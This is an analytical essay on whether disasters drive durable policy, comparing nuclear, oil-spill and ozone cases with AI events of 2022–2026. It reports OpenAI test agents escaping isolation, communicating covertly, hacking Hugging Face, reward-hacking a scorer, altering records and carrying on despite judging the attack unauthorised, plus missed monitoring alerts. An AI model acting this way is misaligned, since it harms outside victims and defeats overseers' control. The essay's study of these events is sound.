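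Heninger's first claim, that a few events do more to set policy than the slower work around them, holds only in a weaker form. Most of the events sped up or redirected changes already under way, and some large reforms needed no crisis. *Recalibrating risk* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of the American programme to cut acid rain, which Congress created in 1990.

The last column of the table warrants a little suspicion, because a historian can find an earlier draft of almost any policy. A guideline or a failed bill shows that someone wanted a change, which is far short of showing that the change would have happened. The events' influence is clearest in the details, such as the tug escorts in Prince William Sound and the NRC's telephone lines.

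An event that seems only to speed up a policy may also determine whether it ever becomes law. Whether a measure gets 49% or 51% of the vote depends a lot on chance, so close American state referendums are a good way to study what happens to proposals that narrowly fail. Many of these proposals became law within the next few decades, but then progress levelled off. A century after the vote, just under 80% of the policies that had barely passed were in place, compared with just under 40% of those that had barely failed. If bills in Congress behave at all similarly, an oil-spill law might never have passed if it had failed in 1990.

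### Five conditions for an international agreement

National governments can act alone, but treaties need many governments to agree. The Option Space proposes five conditions that make a warning shot more likely to lead to one:

1. An established body has the expertise and standing to bring countries together.
2. It is clear what caused the harm.
3. The harm crosses borders.
4. Governments' political interests are compatible.
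5. A technical or legal remedy is available.

Chernobyl met all five conditions. Three Mile Island did no harm abroad, and the international response was voluntary. In 1982, for example, the IAEA began sending teams to review safety at individual plants, but only when a government invited them. After COVID-19, the WHO could hold negotiations and every country had suffered, but governments disagreed about where the virus came from and how much they should share.

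The Montreal Protocol fits less well, because governments signed it before scientists had proved what caused the ozone hole and before the leading substitute for refrigerators was on the market. The Pandemic Agreement was slow to arrive and is weak, but it also became a binding treaty, even though the cause of the pandemic was unsettled and there was little political harmony. The conditions may therefore affect how quickly an agreement is reached and how strong it is more than whether one is reached.

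The Exxon Valdez spill, which The Option Space doesn't discuss, is a more awkward case because the oil stayed in Alaska, yet international rules soon required double hulls. The United States had already required them for new tankers entering its waters, so foreign shipowners had to comply or lose access to a very large market. One country with enough market power may be able to start an international rule even when the harm stays within its borders.

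Four main cases and a brief comparison with Fukushima are not much evidence for testing five conditions. An established body existed in every case, so we can't tell from them what happens without one.

The conditions also overlap. For example, DuPont's hope of selling substitutes was part of the remedy for ozone loss and part of the reason American politics favoured a treaty. Compatible interests are also easy to infer after governments have signed something. The Option Space fairly calls its list "a rough map of what might matter, not a predictive model". It also notes that governments negotiated the Antarctic Treaty and the Outer Space Treaty before any major disaster.

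### How long the policies lasted

Heninger's second claim, that the policies matter for decades, is better supported than his first. The Tuskegee, Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Exxon Valdez, ozone and GM rules are all at least 25 years old. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, 136 countries and international organisations now belong to that treaty.

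Decisions to give up a technology have been less stable. Sweden, Japan and Belgium abandoned their nuclear phase-outs, and Chernobyl's effect on reactor construction faded in some other countries.

Policy is not the only reason for the long pause in reactor building, either. Aleh Cherp, an energy researcher at Lund University in Sweden, and his colleagues studied when the 70 largest countries connected their first commercial reactors. According to the university's environmental institute, the IIIEE, they found that by the 1990s there were no large, rich countries with fast-growing electricity demand left for nuclear power to spread to. That would have slowed its spread even if nobody had feared it.

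### Why policies outlast the alarm

The simplest cause of policy lock-in is that statutes are hard to repeal, because someone has to put repeal on a crowded agenda and then win a majority for it. In the referendum records, policies seem to persist mainly because people stop paying attention to them. Measures that later attracted more interest were somewhat less durable, and there is little sign that voters come to like a measure because it passed.

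Europe's GM rules outlasted the public's worry, until gene editing gave scientists and seed companies a strong reason to fight them. Agency rules, such as the Interior Department's well control rules, are easier to undo.

An industry that stops building also loses its suppliers and skilled workers. Korzekwa notes that most technologies get cheaper fairly predictably as companies make more of them. Nuclear power did too until about 1970, when regulation and public opposition began to limit construction. Costs then rose in the United States, and more slowly in France. The rise began about nine years before Three Mile Island, so the accident could at most have made an existing problem worse.

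The Vogtle reactors in Georgia show how expensive it can be to restart reactor construction. Makarin and colleagues report that the estimated cost of the two reactors rose from $14 billion to $23 billion, and that construction continued only because the federal government promised financial support. Recent Chinese reactors took four to six years and cost about $2 billion each. Lower wages and different rules account for some of that gap, and China's practice of building one reactor after another probably does too. Subsidies and demand from data centres are starting to reverse the American decline.

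Money already spent can protect either a technology or the rule that restricts it. France had so many reactors by 1986 that closing them would have been ruinous. *Measuring the impact of nuclear accidents on energy policy* (Csereklyei, 2014) found more generally that countries already adding nuclear capacity were likely to add more. With CFCs and tankers, the investment protected the rule. Companies that had paid for new factories or double hulls did not want to compete with rivals that hadn't, though this protection lasts only as long as the equipment does.

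Some groups gain from a restriction without investing in anything new. Coal companies and miners benefited from limits on nuclear power, and Europe's GM-free food businesses benefit from strict labelling. Makarin and colleagues found that American newspapers with more fossil-fuel advertising published more anti-nuclear articles after Chernobyl, although the industry did not noticeably increase its ad spending. The newspapers may have wanted to please their advertisers, or their readers may already have opposed nuclear power.

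Regulators also have an interest in caution. Korzekwa points out that they get blamed if they approve something that goes wrong but get little credit if it goes well, and nobody holds them responsible for the benefits lost when they refuse something. These incentives may help keep ethics boards strict about human challenge trials.

Public opinion is the least settled of these causes. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that people came to associate Chernobyl and Fukushima with corruption, secrecy and concentrated power. If so, safer reactors would address only part of the public's objection, which may help explain why Italians rejected nuclear power twice, 24 years apart.

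But opinion has moved considerably in the United States. *Three Mile Island and the Exaggerated Risk of Nuclear Power* cites CBS News polls in which support for building new plants fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% in 1979 and 34% in 1986. Support recovered to 57% by 2008, then fell to 43% after Fukushima. These figures are second-hand, but if they are roughly right, each accident frightened Americans, who then largely got over it. High energy prices and worry about the climate have since helped nuclear power's supporters in Europe and Japan too.

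### Good policies and bad policies

These causes can preserve a bad policy as easily as a good one. In the American referendums, measures seemed about equally persistent regardless of their subject, political leaning or expected effect on the budget. A rule's age is therefore weak evidence of whether it is worth keeping.

The treaty on early warning is easy to justify keeping, because reactors can still leak across borders and promising to notify other countries places almost no burden on governments. The rules on tankers and reactor emergencies also address dangers that still exist, though their cost is reasonably debatable. The EU's treatment of gene-edited plants was harder to defend, because the law was older than the technique. Many opponents of GM crops nevertheless see the law's survival as a success.

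The Montreal Protocol's first limits were too weak, but regular reviews kept them from becoming permanent. The EU's 2001 directive also provided for review, but only of individual crops. Nothing similar made lawmakers reconsider which plants should count as genetically modified.

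## AI's own risk events and the policy that followed, 2022 to 2026

In the most serious AI risk event so far, which became public in July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision) that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's servers. By early December, Congress had passed no law in response. Three earlier events did lead to binding rules, two in the European Union and one in California.

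### Three events that led to rules

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. The EU adopted its AI Act on May 21, 2024, a response lag of nearly 18 months. The Act's rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, began to apply in August 2025.

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. That draft had no specific rules for general-purpose models, but EU governments began discussing some later that year. They agreed on their own version of the Act on December 6, 2022. ChatGPT had come out only six days earlier, so it can't have been the reason for that version.

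ChatGPT more plausibly affected how much the rules demanded. The governments' version left most of the details for later. In June 2023, the European Parliament wanted specific duties for companies that build models like the one behind ChatGPT. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy still wanted to rely on codes of conduct instead. The final Act requires these companies to publish a summary of their training data, and makers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks". It is hard to imagine Parliament holding out against three of the EU's largest governments if few voters had heard of the technology, though nobody can test that.

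In California, a chatbot bill followed a teenager's death, and there seems to have been no earlier draft. In February 2024, Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of conversations with a companion chatbot, a program designed to act as a friend or romantic partner. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the chatbot's maker, Character.AI, that October. State senator Steve Padilla introduced the bill three months later, Garcia campaigned for it, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on October 13, 2025. The law requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind children to take breaks.

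In August 2025, the parents of a second teenager, Adam Raine, sued OpenAI over his death. The California Senate had already passed the bill, so his case could only have helped it through the last stages. Legislators acted before any court had decided whether a chatbot caused either death. On the day Newsom signed the law, he also vetoed a stricter bill that could have kept children from using many companion chatbots altogether.

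The third event began in late December 2025, when users of the social network X started using its chatbot, Grok, to turn ordinary photographs of women and children into sexualised images. The EU responded by banning AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The ban became law on July 27, 2026, within seven months of the scandal, and has applied since December 2.

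Lawmakers could move quickly because they already had a bill to amend, a package the Commission had proposed in November 2025 to simplify and delay parts of the AI Act. The proposal contained no such ban, so the scandal very likely explains why lawmakers added one. A 2024 directive already required EU countries to make sharing such images a crime by June 2027, so the idea was not entirely new. The package also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review, so anger about one use of AI evidently did not stop lawmakers from relaxing the rules on others.

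These cases are easy to remember because rules followed them, but other events had little effect. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude models to carry out much of a spying campaign. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* says people had almost forgotten the incident by the new year. In April 2026 Anthropic said that its Mythos model had broken out of a test environment, reached the internet and posted on public web pages without instructions. That also drew little reaction from the press or policymakers, though it closely resembled the first stage of the OpenAI incident in July. One difference was that the OpenAI incident had an outside victim, which went public before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible.

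### The breach of Hugging Face

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a platform that hosts more than a million AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI system had broken into its servers. Five days later, OpenAI admitted that the system was its own.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had been testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It had given them fewer safeguards than its products have, to see what they could do. In the test, ExploitGym, a model must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those may be impossible.

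The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They got around both restrictions by turning an internal file service into a message board and then into a route to the internet. Between July 10 and 13, they used login details they had found online, along with several unknown software flaws, to get into Hugging Face.

Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's research systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI says the breach did not affect its customers' data.

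Two reports came out on August 26, one by OpenAI and the other by METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study the risks of advanced AI. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged some 70,000 messages and that about 700 of those agents had joined the attack, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

The second report also corrected the usual account of why the agents attacked. The most common of several reasons in the agents' logs was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, had written in July that the AI systems had decided to steal the test's answers. But *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) shows that the agents already had a way to produce the answers. Within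 four hours of setting up the new message board, they had found a method of cheating that worked on every task. They then read the published paper about the test and wrongly concluded that the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating.

OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how a model had found the code, so the agents gained nothing from attacking Hugging Face, even by the standards of the test.

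OpenAI blames four habits for the agents' behaviour: they looked for unintended ways to score well (reward hacking), kept trying tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission, and adopted goals from one another. OpenAI's training may have encouraged some of this, because it sometimes rewarded models after they broke the rules. In the logs, agents also reasoned that an attack on Hugging Face was probably unauthorised and then carried on.

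OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents. An internal team saw an agent using a message board in late May. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but the on-call staff let the test continue. In early July the agents overloaded the file service until it failed. The security team rebuilt it, which wiped the message board, and testing resumed. The leaders of that repair did not know what the other team had seen in May. Another alert on July 19, about a week after the break-in, led OpenAI to connect the break-in to its agents. The nuclear industry had made a similar mistake before Three Mile Island, when it overlooked the 1977 problems at Davis-Besse.

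The public account still has large gaps. OpenAI limited the outside investigation by METR and Redwood to the agents' behaviour from July 7 to 13. The two groups did not assess the company's safeguards, the full extent of the damage or OpenAI's own report. They took no payment, but CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* reports that they had only six days with limited records. The break-in at OpenAI itself continued after July 13, so no outside group has published an assessment of it. Forlini says OpenAI did not release the instructions it gave the agents.

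More incidents came to light over the next two months. Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked four organisations during testing, and Meta disclosed one case. Researchers found about 18,000 messages between OpenAI's agents on a German wiki. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had reached RubyGems, a widely used library of software. Researchers say the agents uploaded some 2,000 malicious packages there, while OpenAI calls their actions "benign" (*Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, The Nation). *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) mentions attacks on government websites in the United States and Australia. It also cites a report that AI companies are investigating tens of thousands of incidents, though a count that large probably includes many trivial ones.

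### Did the agents go rogue?

Many news outlets wrote that OpenAI's models had "gone rogue". Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, objected the day after OpenAI's disclosure. OpenAI had told the models to do well on a hacking test and given them the tools to do it. Khlaaf argued that people were mistaking a badly designed reward for autonomy, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’* later advised reporters not to hype machines' supposed humanity.

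Kate Klonick, a law professor at St. John's University, made the most detailed version of the objection in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed* (2026). She argues that OpenAI described its failure in a way that advertised its product. A model so determined that it hacks a real company by accident sounds impressive, and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. Klonick thinks the models got out "because someone left the door open", and that talk of rogue machines distracts from ordinary negligence. She doesn't claim that OpenAI staged the breach. Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) also calls the breach a major security failure that OpenAI turned into publicity, but considers the danger real and not limited to one company.

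In *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, Olson (2026) made a similar complaint after the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote about "agent civilizations" and compared individual agents to Alexander the Great and his father. She said there was no evidence the agents felt anything, and that stories like these draw attention away from the people at OpenAI who missed the warning signs.

People who worry about losing control of AI were alarmed for almost the same reason that Khlaaf was not. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Institute noted that nobody had used the AI to do harm. The models attacked a company while trying to pass a test. If an AI system can do that while pursuing a dull goal, it can be dangerous without malice. One of the outside investigators, writing in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one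 people will get. OpenAI has also called the incident a "warning shot".

Much of the disagreement comes from people using "rogue" to mean different things. The August reports show that the agents did things nobody had asked for, and that they sometimes acknowledged this in their logs. The reports give much less evidence that the agents had turned against people. The agents did try to alter records of what they had done, but Greenblatt writes that they were nearly always trying to fool the automatic scorer and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

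The reports also strengthen the case Klonick made against OpenAI before they came out. They describe missed alerts, poor communication between teams, and training that rewarded cheating. But her image of an open door is too simple, because the agents also exploited flaws that nobody knew about. The evidence fits both explanations, that the company was careless and that the AI system was capable but badly directed.

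The choice of word could still affect policy. People who fear an overly powerful machine will want an off switch. Klonick prefers mandatory incident reports, independent audits, security standards for internal tests, and liability when a company harms others. The facts mostly support her, because OpenAI could have stopped the test at any time, but its staff did not realise that they needed to. She also warns that rules, such as those behind cookie notices on websites, are hard to replace once companies have adapted to them.

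### The first ten weeks

On July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. According to *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models* (Stan, 2026), the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown of any system judged capable of "catastrophic harm". Companies would also have to report incidents and preserve the evidence, which is part of what Klonick wants. Klonick reports that the bill would apply to companies with $500 million in AI revenue and models that cost at least $100 million in computing to train, with penalties of up to $20 million a day.

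The bill did not advance, and little else happened in Washington at first. On July 30, Branch (2026) complained in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* that the breach had led to no significant oversight by Congress and no full response from the administration. Branch works for Public Citizen, a group that campaigns for stricter regulation, but his account matches the record.

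The companies reacted faster. OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible and put more effort into monitoring its agents. On August 18 it said it had paused some training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. Anthropic said on August 31 that it had stopped outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks. In late September, after further incidents, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again and said it would resume only when it was confident in its safeguards.

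The breach was only one reason for these pauses. OpenAI said it was strengthening its safeguards partly because of the breach and "separately" because of the abilities of Astra, its next model. The first pauses were also short, and by early September both companies were releasing their most advanced models.

State officials had meanwhile begun to investigate. In late August the Alabama attorney general's office sent OpenAI a subpoena, and other states told the company to keep its internal documents. These steps used existing state powers. Some state laws on advanced AI also predated the breach. California and New York had passed theirs in 2025. Illinois had signed its law on AI audits before the Hugging Face breach became public, so the law was not a response to the breach, although the two came close together.

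Congress became much more active in mid-September, eight weeks after the breach and about a week after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that AI could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. Other current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had voiced similar fears. In *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, Solender (2026) credits these warnings with prompting several new efforts by both parties and reviving older bills. The heads of both companies were also calling for slower development.

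President Trump rejected the idea on September 14, calling the fear of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" and writing that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He added that the government already had great power over AI companies. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that companies could police themselves and that a moratorium would end the country's lead over China. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found that no bill had enough support to pass.

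On September 16, ten members of the House, including three Republicans, asked their leaders to act quickly. Their letter, quoted by Common Dreams, cited the Hugging Face attack and urged Congress to respond to "these warning shots before true catastrophes occur". Johnson had already signalled that the House would not act before a recess that lasted until after the election.

The administration then chose a voluntary agreement, which Trump signed on September 29 with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The companies agreed to have internal and external auditors assess safety, but nobody can enforce the promise. The White House called it "morally binding". At a Senate hearing the next day, Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal replied that companies could stop being morally bound.

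That hearing was about attacks by AI agents, with the Hugging Face breach as the main example. Josh Hawley, the Republican chairman, wanted AI companies to pay for the harm their products do, as other manufacturers must. METR's president, Chris Painter, asked companies and the government to publish more about incidents and about how well safeguards work. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, reports that the senators did not agree on what to do next.

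Hugging Face, the victim of the breach, was not asking for a new law either. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, wants meaningful penalties for AI cyberattacks but thinks existing law can probably provide them. Townhall's *Even After an AI Cyberattack, Hugging Face’s CEO Says We Doesn’t Need* (2026), from a conservative outlet, uses his remarks to argue that new rules would protect the largest AI companies from competition. Delangue has an interest too, because rules on advanced models could restrict the openly shared ones his company hosts. His position still made the breach less useful to campaigners than the death of the Florida boy, whose mother had herself campaigned for the California bill.

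### The election and the new Congress

On November 3, Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress.

That figure is weak evidence about the breach, because the question combined AI with data centres. A voter angry about her electricity bill or a building site near her house would have given the same answer as one afraid of an AI takeover. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres, so many of them probably had complaints like hers. In September, a poll by AP and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, had found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. That poll came after both the breach and the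 employees' warnings, and people can hold that view because they are worried about their jobs.

In November 2026, House members from both parties founded an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which more than two dozen members have joined. They plan to help write bills. They also intend to quickly work out the causes when an AI system malfunctions or is compromised, and to advise Congress (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). They probably took on this second role because of what they learned over the summer. The caucus has no legal powers, but it could keep the subject under discussion after the public loses interest.

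As of December 4, Congress had passed no statute setting safety rules for frontier models. In April 2025 it passed the narrower Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including AI fakes, without their consent. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found several bills and drafts in circulation but no clear agreement on which ideas could become law.

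| Measure | Proposed | Main content | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill | September 2025 | Federal programme to test advanced AI | Not passed |
| FRONTIER Act | June 2026 | Incident reports, audits, emergency powers | Not passed, under revision |
| AI Kill Switch Act | July 2026 | Shutdown switches and federal shutdown orders | Not passed |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | September 2026 | Ban on superintelligence, pause on advanced development | Not passed |
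| White House accord | September 2026 | Internal and external auditors | Signed, voluntary |
| Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act | September 2026 | Faster permits, limits on what data centres add to electricity bills | Advanced by the Senate, 73 to 25 |

The bill that has advanced furthest is about permits and electricity, not the safety of AI models. The most complete safety bill, the FRONTIER Act, predates the breach by a month. It would make large developers report incidents and pay for independent audits. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Internal use matters because OpenAI had not released the model that led the attack. Klonick, MacCarthy and Beier all complain that most rules apply only once a company releases a product.

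Representative Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic author, has been rewriting it since the election. Lau and colleagues cite a report that her new version would expand incident reporting and override only weaker state laws. It would also require companies to disclose when they use AI to build better AI with little human involvement. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not yet agreed to the changes.

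### How much of this did the breach cause?

The breach very likely caused the AI Kill Switch Act, which Lieu and Moran introduced two days after OpenAI's disclosure and defended by saying that AI systems can go rogue. It also led to the Senate hearing and to bills that would make companies liable when their agents hack someone. Hawley and Blumenthal had proposed federal testing ten months earlier, but in September they told their leaders that the attacks had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger. The breach gave them a new argument for their existing bill, as the Exxon Valdez spill had done for supporters of oil-spill laws.

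It is much harder to say how far the breach explains the general demand for regulation. A photograph in *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (Huo, 2026) shows people marching in San Francisco to "Stop the AI Race" on July 11, five days before Hugging Face disclosed anything. The Trump administration had also already intervened. By Klonick's account, in June it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models from the public, and it persuaded OpenAI to delay one of the two models that later took part in the attack.

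The employees' warnings are the strongest rival explanation for the activity in September, because they came much closer to it in time. But their effect is hard to separate from that of the breach, because a researcher who says that AI could escape human control is easier to believe a few weeks after hundreds of agents have broken into a company. The House letter and its supporters mentioned both the warnings and the breach. The warnings' effect would be easier to judge if the employees had spoken out in June, before the breach.

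An unrelated scandal may lead to the next federal law on AI. In November Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, the leading AI chipmaker, admitted to an affair with a woman whom American officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. She had worked for an Nvidia customer that faced allegations of helping to get restricted chips to China. Leaders of both parties in the House now support adding limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill. If Congress passes the limits this winter, about half a year after the Hugging Face breach, the breach will have had little to do with them.

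By early December, less than five months had passed since Hugging Face's disclosure. Governments took five months to agree on the Chernobyl conventions, 17 to pass the Oil Pollution Act and 28 to sign the Montreal Protocol, so the lack of a statute is weak evidence that there won't be one. But Congress is moving more slowly than it did after the Exxon Valdez ran aground in 1989, when the Senate passed its version of an oil-spill law within five months. Neither chamber has passed a safety bill for frontier models.

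With a 17-month lag, a federal law would come in December 2027. Supporters of the 2010 oil-spill bill lost the House before it became law, whereas the 2026 election gave control of Congress to Democrats, who favor regulating AI more than Republicans do. Democrats will have 56 senators, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers.

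## Why the analogy may fail for AI

Using the Oil Pollution Act to guess when Congress might pass an AI law assumes that AI will follow the same course as older industries. Several features of AI make that doubtful. Most suggest that policy will come later or achieve less than it did for oil tankers and CFCs, though a few suggest the opposite.

The best evidence for pessimism is that AI models spread quickly and a great deal of money depends on them. There is also fairly good evidence that people may not blame AI for a disaster, or may respond to one by using more AI. AI is certainly improving fast, but it is less clear how much this matters for policy. The evidence is weakest for the worst possibility, that the first serious failure will leave nobody able to respond.

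### Copied models and economic weight

Germany could close its reactors because each stood in a known place and needed a licence. A trained AI model is mostly a file of weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it does. Some companies publish these weights, and anyone with suitable computers can then copy and run the model. A government can tell a company to stop offering an open-weight model, but it can't collect the copies people have already downloaded.

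The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open models took to match closed models' scores. On December 3, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Hacking ability seems to spread more slowly. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that the best open model could do what closed models could do six to seven months earlier.

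If an accident with the best closed model led to a law after 17 months, as the Exxon Valdez spill did, open models of similar general ability would have been available for about 14 months by then, based on Raschka's figures. Based on Barry's figures, open models of similar hacking ability would have been available for 10 or 11 months. These estimates are rough because a model can match another's test scores without having the ability that caused the accident.

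Businesses are also coming to depend on open models. On OpenRouter, a service that lets companies use many different models, Chinese models' share of business use rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in July 2026, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*. OpenRouter's customers are probably quicker than most to switch to a cheaper model, so the share across the economy may be much lower.

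When the White House hinted in late July that it might ban American companies from using Chinese models, the industry objected at once. Nvidia's chief executive published a letter against restrictions on open models, and 235 companies had signed it by the end of the week. Google and OpenAI were among them, although both sell closed models that compete with the Chinese ones.

The companies that sell closed models have even more at stake. According to @IT, OpenAI and Anthropic have to justify valuations of close to $1 trillion, while China supports its developers through a state fund of about $8 billion and other means. The oil industry fought the double-hull rule over far smaller sums. General-purpose AI also has no ready substitute, unlike CFCs.

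But governments mainly need a substitute for a product when they want to ban it. The Oil Pollution Act let companies keep selling oil as long as they carried it in safer ships. A government could similarly require AI companies to test their models more carefully, and businesses could keep using existing models while they waited for new ones.

Open weights also make it harder to recall a model than to limit new ones. Training the most capable models still takes many specialised chips, which governments can track. Running the largest open models also takes powerful hardware. @IT describes Kimi K3 as too big to run locally in practice, so a government could regulate the companies that host it, at least those within its borders.

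### Attribution and misdirected alarm

An AI disaster would help campaigners for regulation only if people blamed AI and wanted less of it as a result. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) want governments to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. They have listed eight things an event would need in order to bring about an effective response:

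1. It is likely to happen.
2. It happens while there is still time to act.
3. It makes a vivid impression.
4. It is sudden.
5. It surprises people enough to make them reconsider their views.
6. People believe that AI caused it, whether or not they are right.
7. It turns people against further AI development.
8. Somebody has a suitable policy ready.

This standard is demanding because the MIRI paper counts only a response that would prevent superintelligence, so a law that protects teenagers from chatbots would not qualify. Mad cow disease would also fail the sixth test as a warning about GM crops, yet it helped the campaign against them.

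The MIRI paper applies every test except the last to several possible disasters, and finds serious weaknesses in each. A pandemic started with AI's help would be vivid, sudden and surprising, but it might be impossible to prove that AI was involved. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and a virus might carry no sign that AI had helped to design it. An AI company could search its records for the relevant conversations, if it had kept them and was willing to share them. But a careful attacker could spread the work over several accounts or use an open model that nobody monitors. Doctors and governments would also be using AI to fight the disease, so many people might want more AI after the pandemic.

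The American limits on virus research show that a government can act without settling what caused a pandemic, but they took more than six years, which is a very long time in AI.

Military uses of AI seem more likely to start a race than a backlash. For several years the American armed forces have used the Maven Smart System to help choose targets, and it now has an estimated 80,000 users. Language models have reportedly made its targeting five times faster. Much of this work is secret and the changes have been gradual, so there may never be a single moment that shocks the public. If a rival caught up, Americans would probably want to regain their lead, as they did when the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957. Within a year Congress passed a law that put billions of dollars into education, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled.

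Pictures of armed robots hunting people would be more disturbing, but the war in Ukraine has already produced such pictures. Ukraine's defence ministry counted nearly 24,500 missions by ground robots in the first quarter of 2026, and its general staff credits robots with reducing casualties by up to 30%. People who hear that may want robots for their own army. The MIRI paper suggests that police robots in a rich democracy would cause more outrage, but people might blame the police or the robots' manufacturer instead of the companies that develop advanced AI.

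An attack on essential services would be hard to ignore. In 2021 hackers demanded a ransom from Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the south-eastern United States. The company shut the pipeline, drivers queued for petrol, and the White House stepped in, although the hackers had done no physical damage. If AI helped with such an attack, investigators could often tell, for example because the attackers changed their code faster than people can. But the MIRI paper predicts that most of the alarm would turn into demand for AI that defends against attacks. If the hackers worked for a hostile state, the public would probably be angrier with that state than with any AI company.

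Something similar happened on a small scale after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The company asked closed models to help it respond, but their safeguards made them refuse, according to @IT. It used GLM, an open Chinese model, instead. One could reasonably conclude that defenders need AI with fewer restrictions, which is nearly the opposite of the lesson many campaigners drew. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* warns those campaigners against expecting a disaster to bring them easy support.

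People may also get used to AI misbehaving, a process known as normalisation. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that around 2010 some people expected the world to take notice if an AI lied to its creators or tried to escape. AI systems have since done both in tests, and the supplement describes the response as "a collective shrug". Each new incident is only slightly worse than the last, so it hardly seems like news.

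The pseudonymous writer Gwern has a related complaint about people who promise to take a danger seriously once there has been a warning shot. They seem to count an event as a warning shot only if it convinces them, so they can always decide that the latest one doesn't qualify. Some sceptics are hard to persuade. In a study that the psychologist Philip Tetlock helped to run, one group put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%. They said that a series of AI accidents that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage would raise their estimate only to 0.25%.

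However, politicians can pass a law without expecting a catastrophe. The European Union banned AI systems that make sexualised images of real people because Grok had already made such images. Repeated events can also persuade people instead of boring them, as air crashes persuaded Kingdon's transport experts. Normalisation is a real risk, but the breach of Hugging Face still got plenty of attention.

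### Speed

The usual measure of how fast AI is improving comes from METR, one of the groups that investigated the breach. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to an AI model, and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. Task length here measures difficulty, and the model often finishes much faster than a person would.

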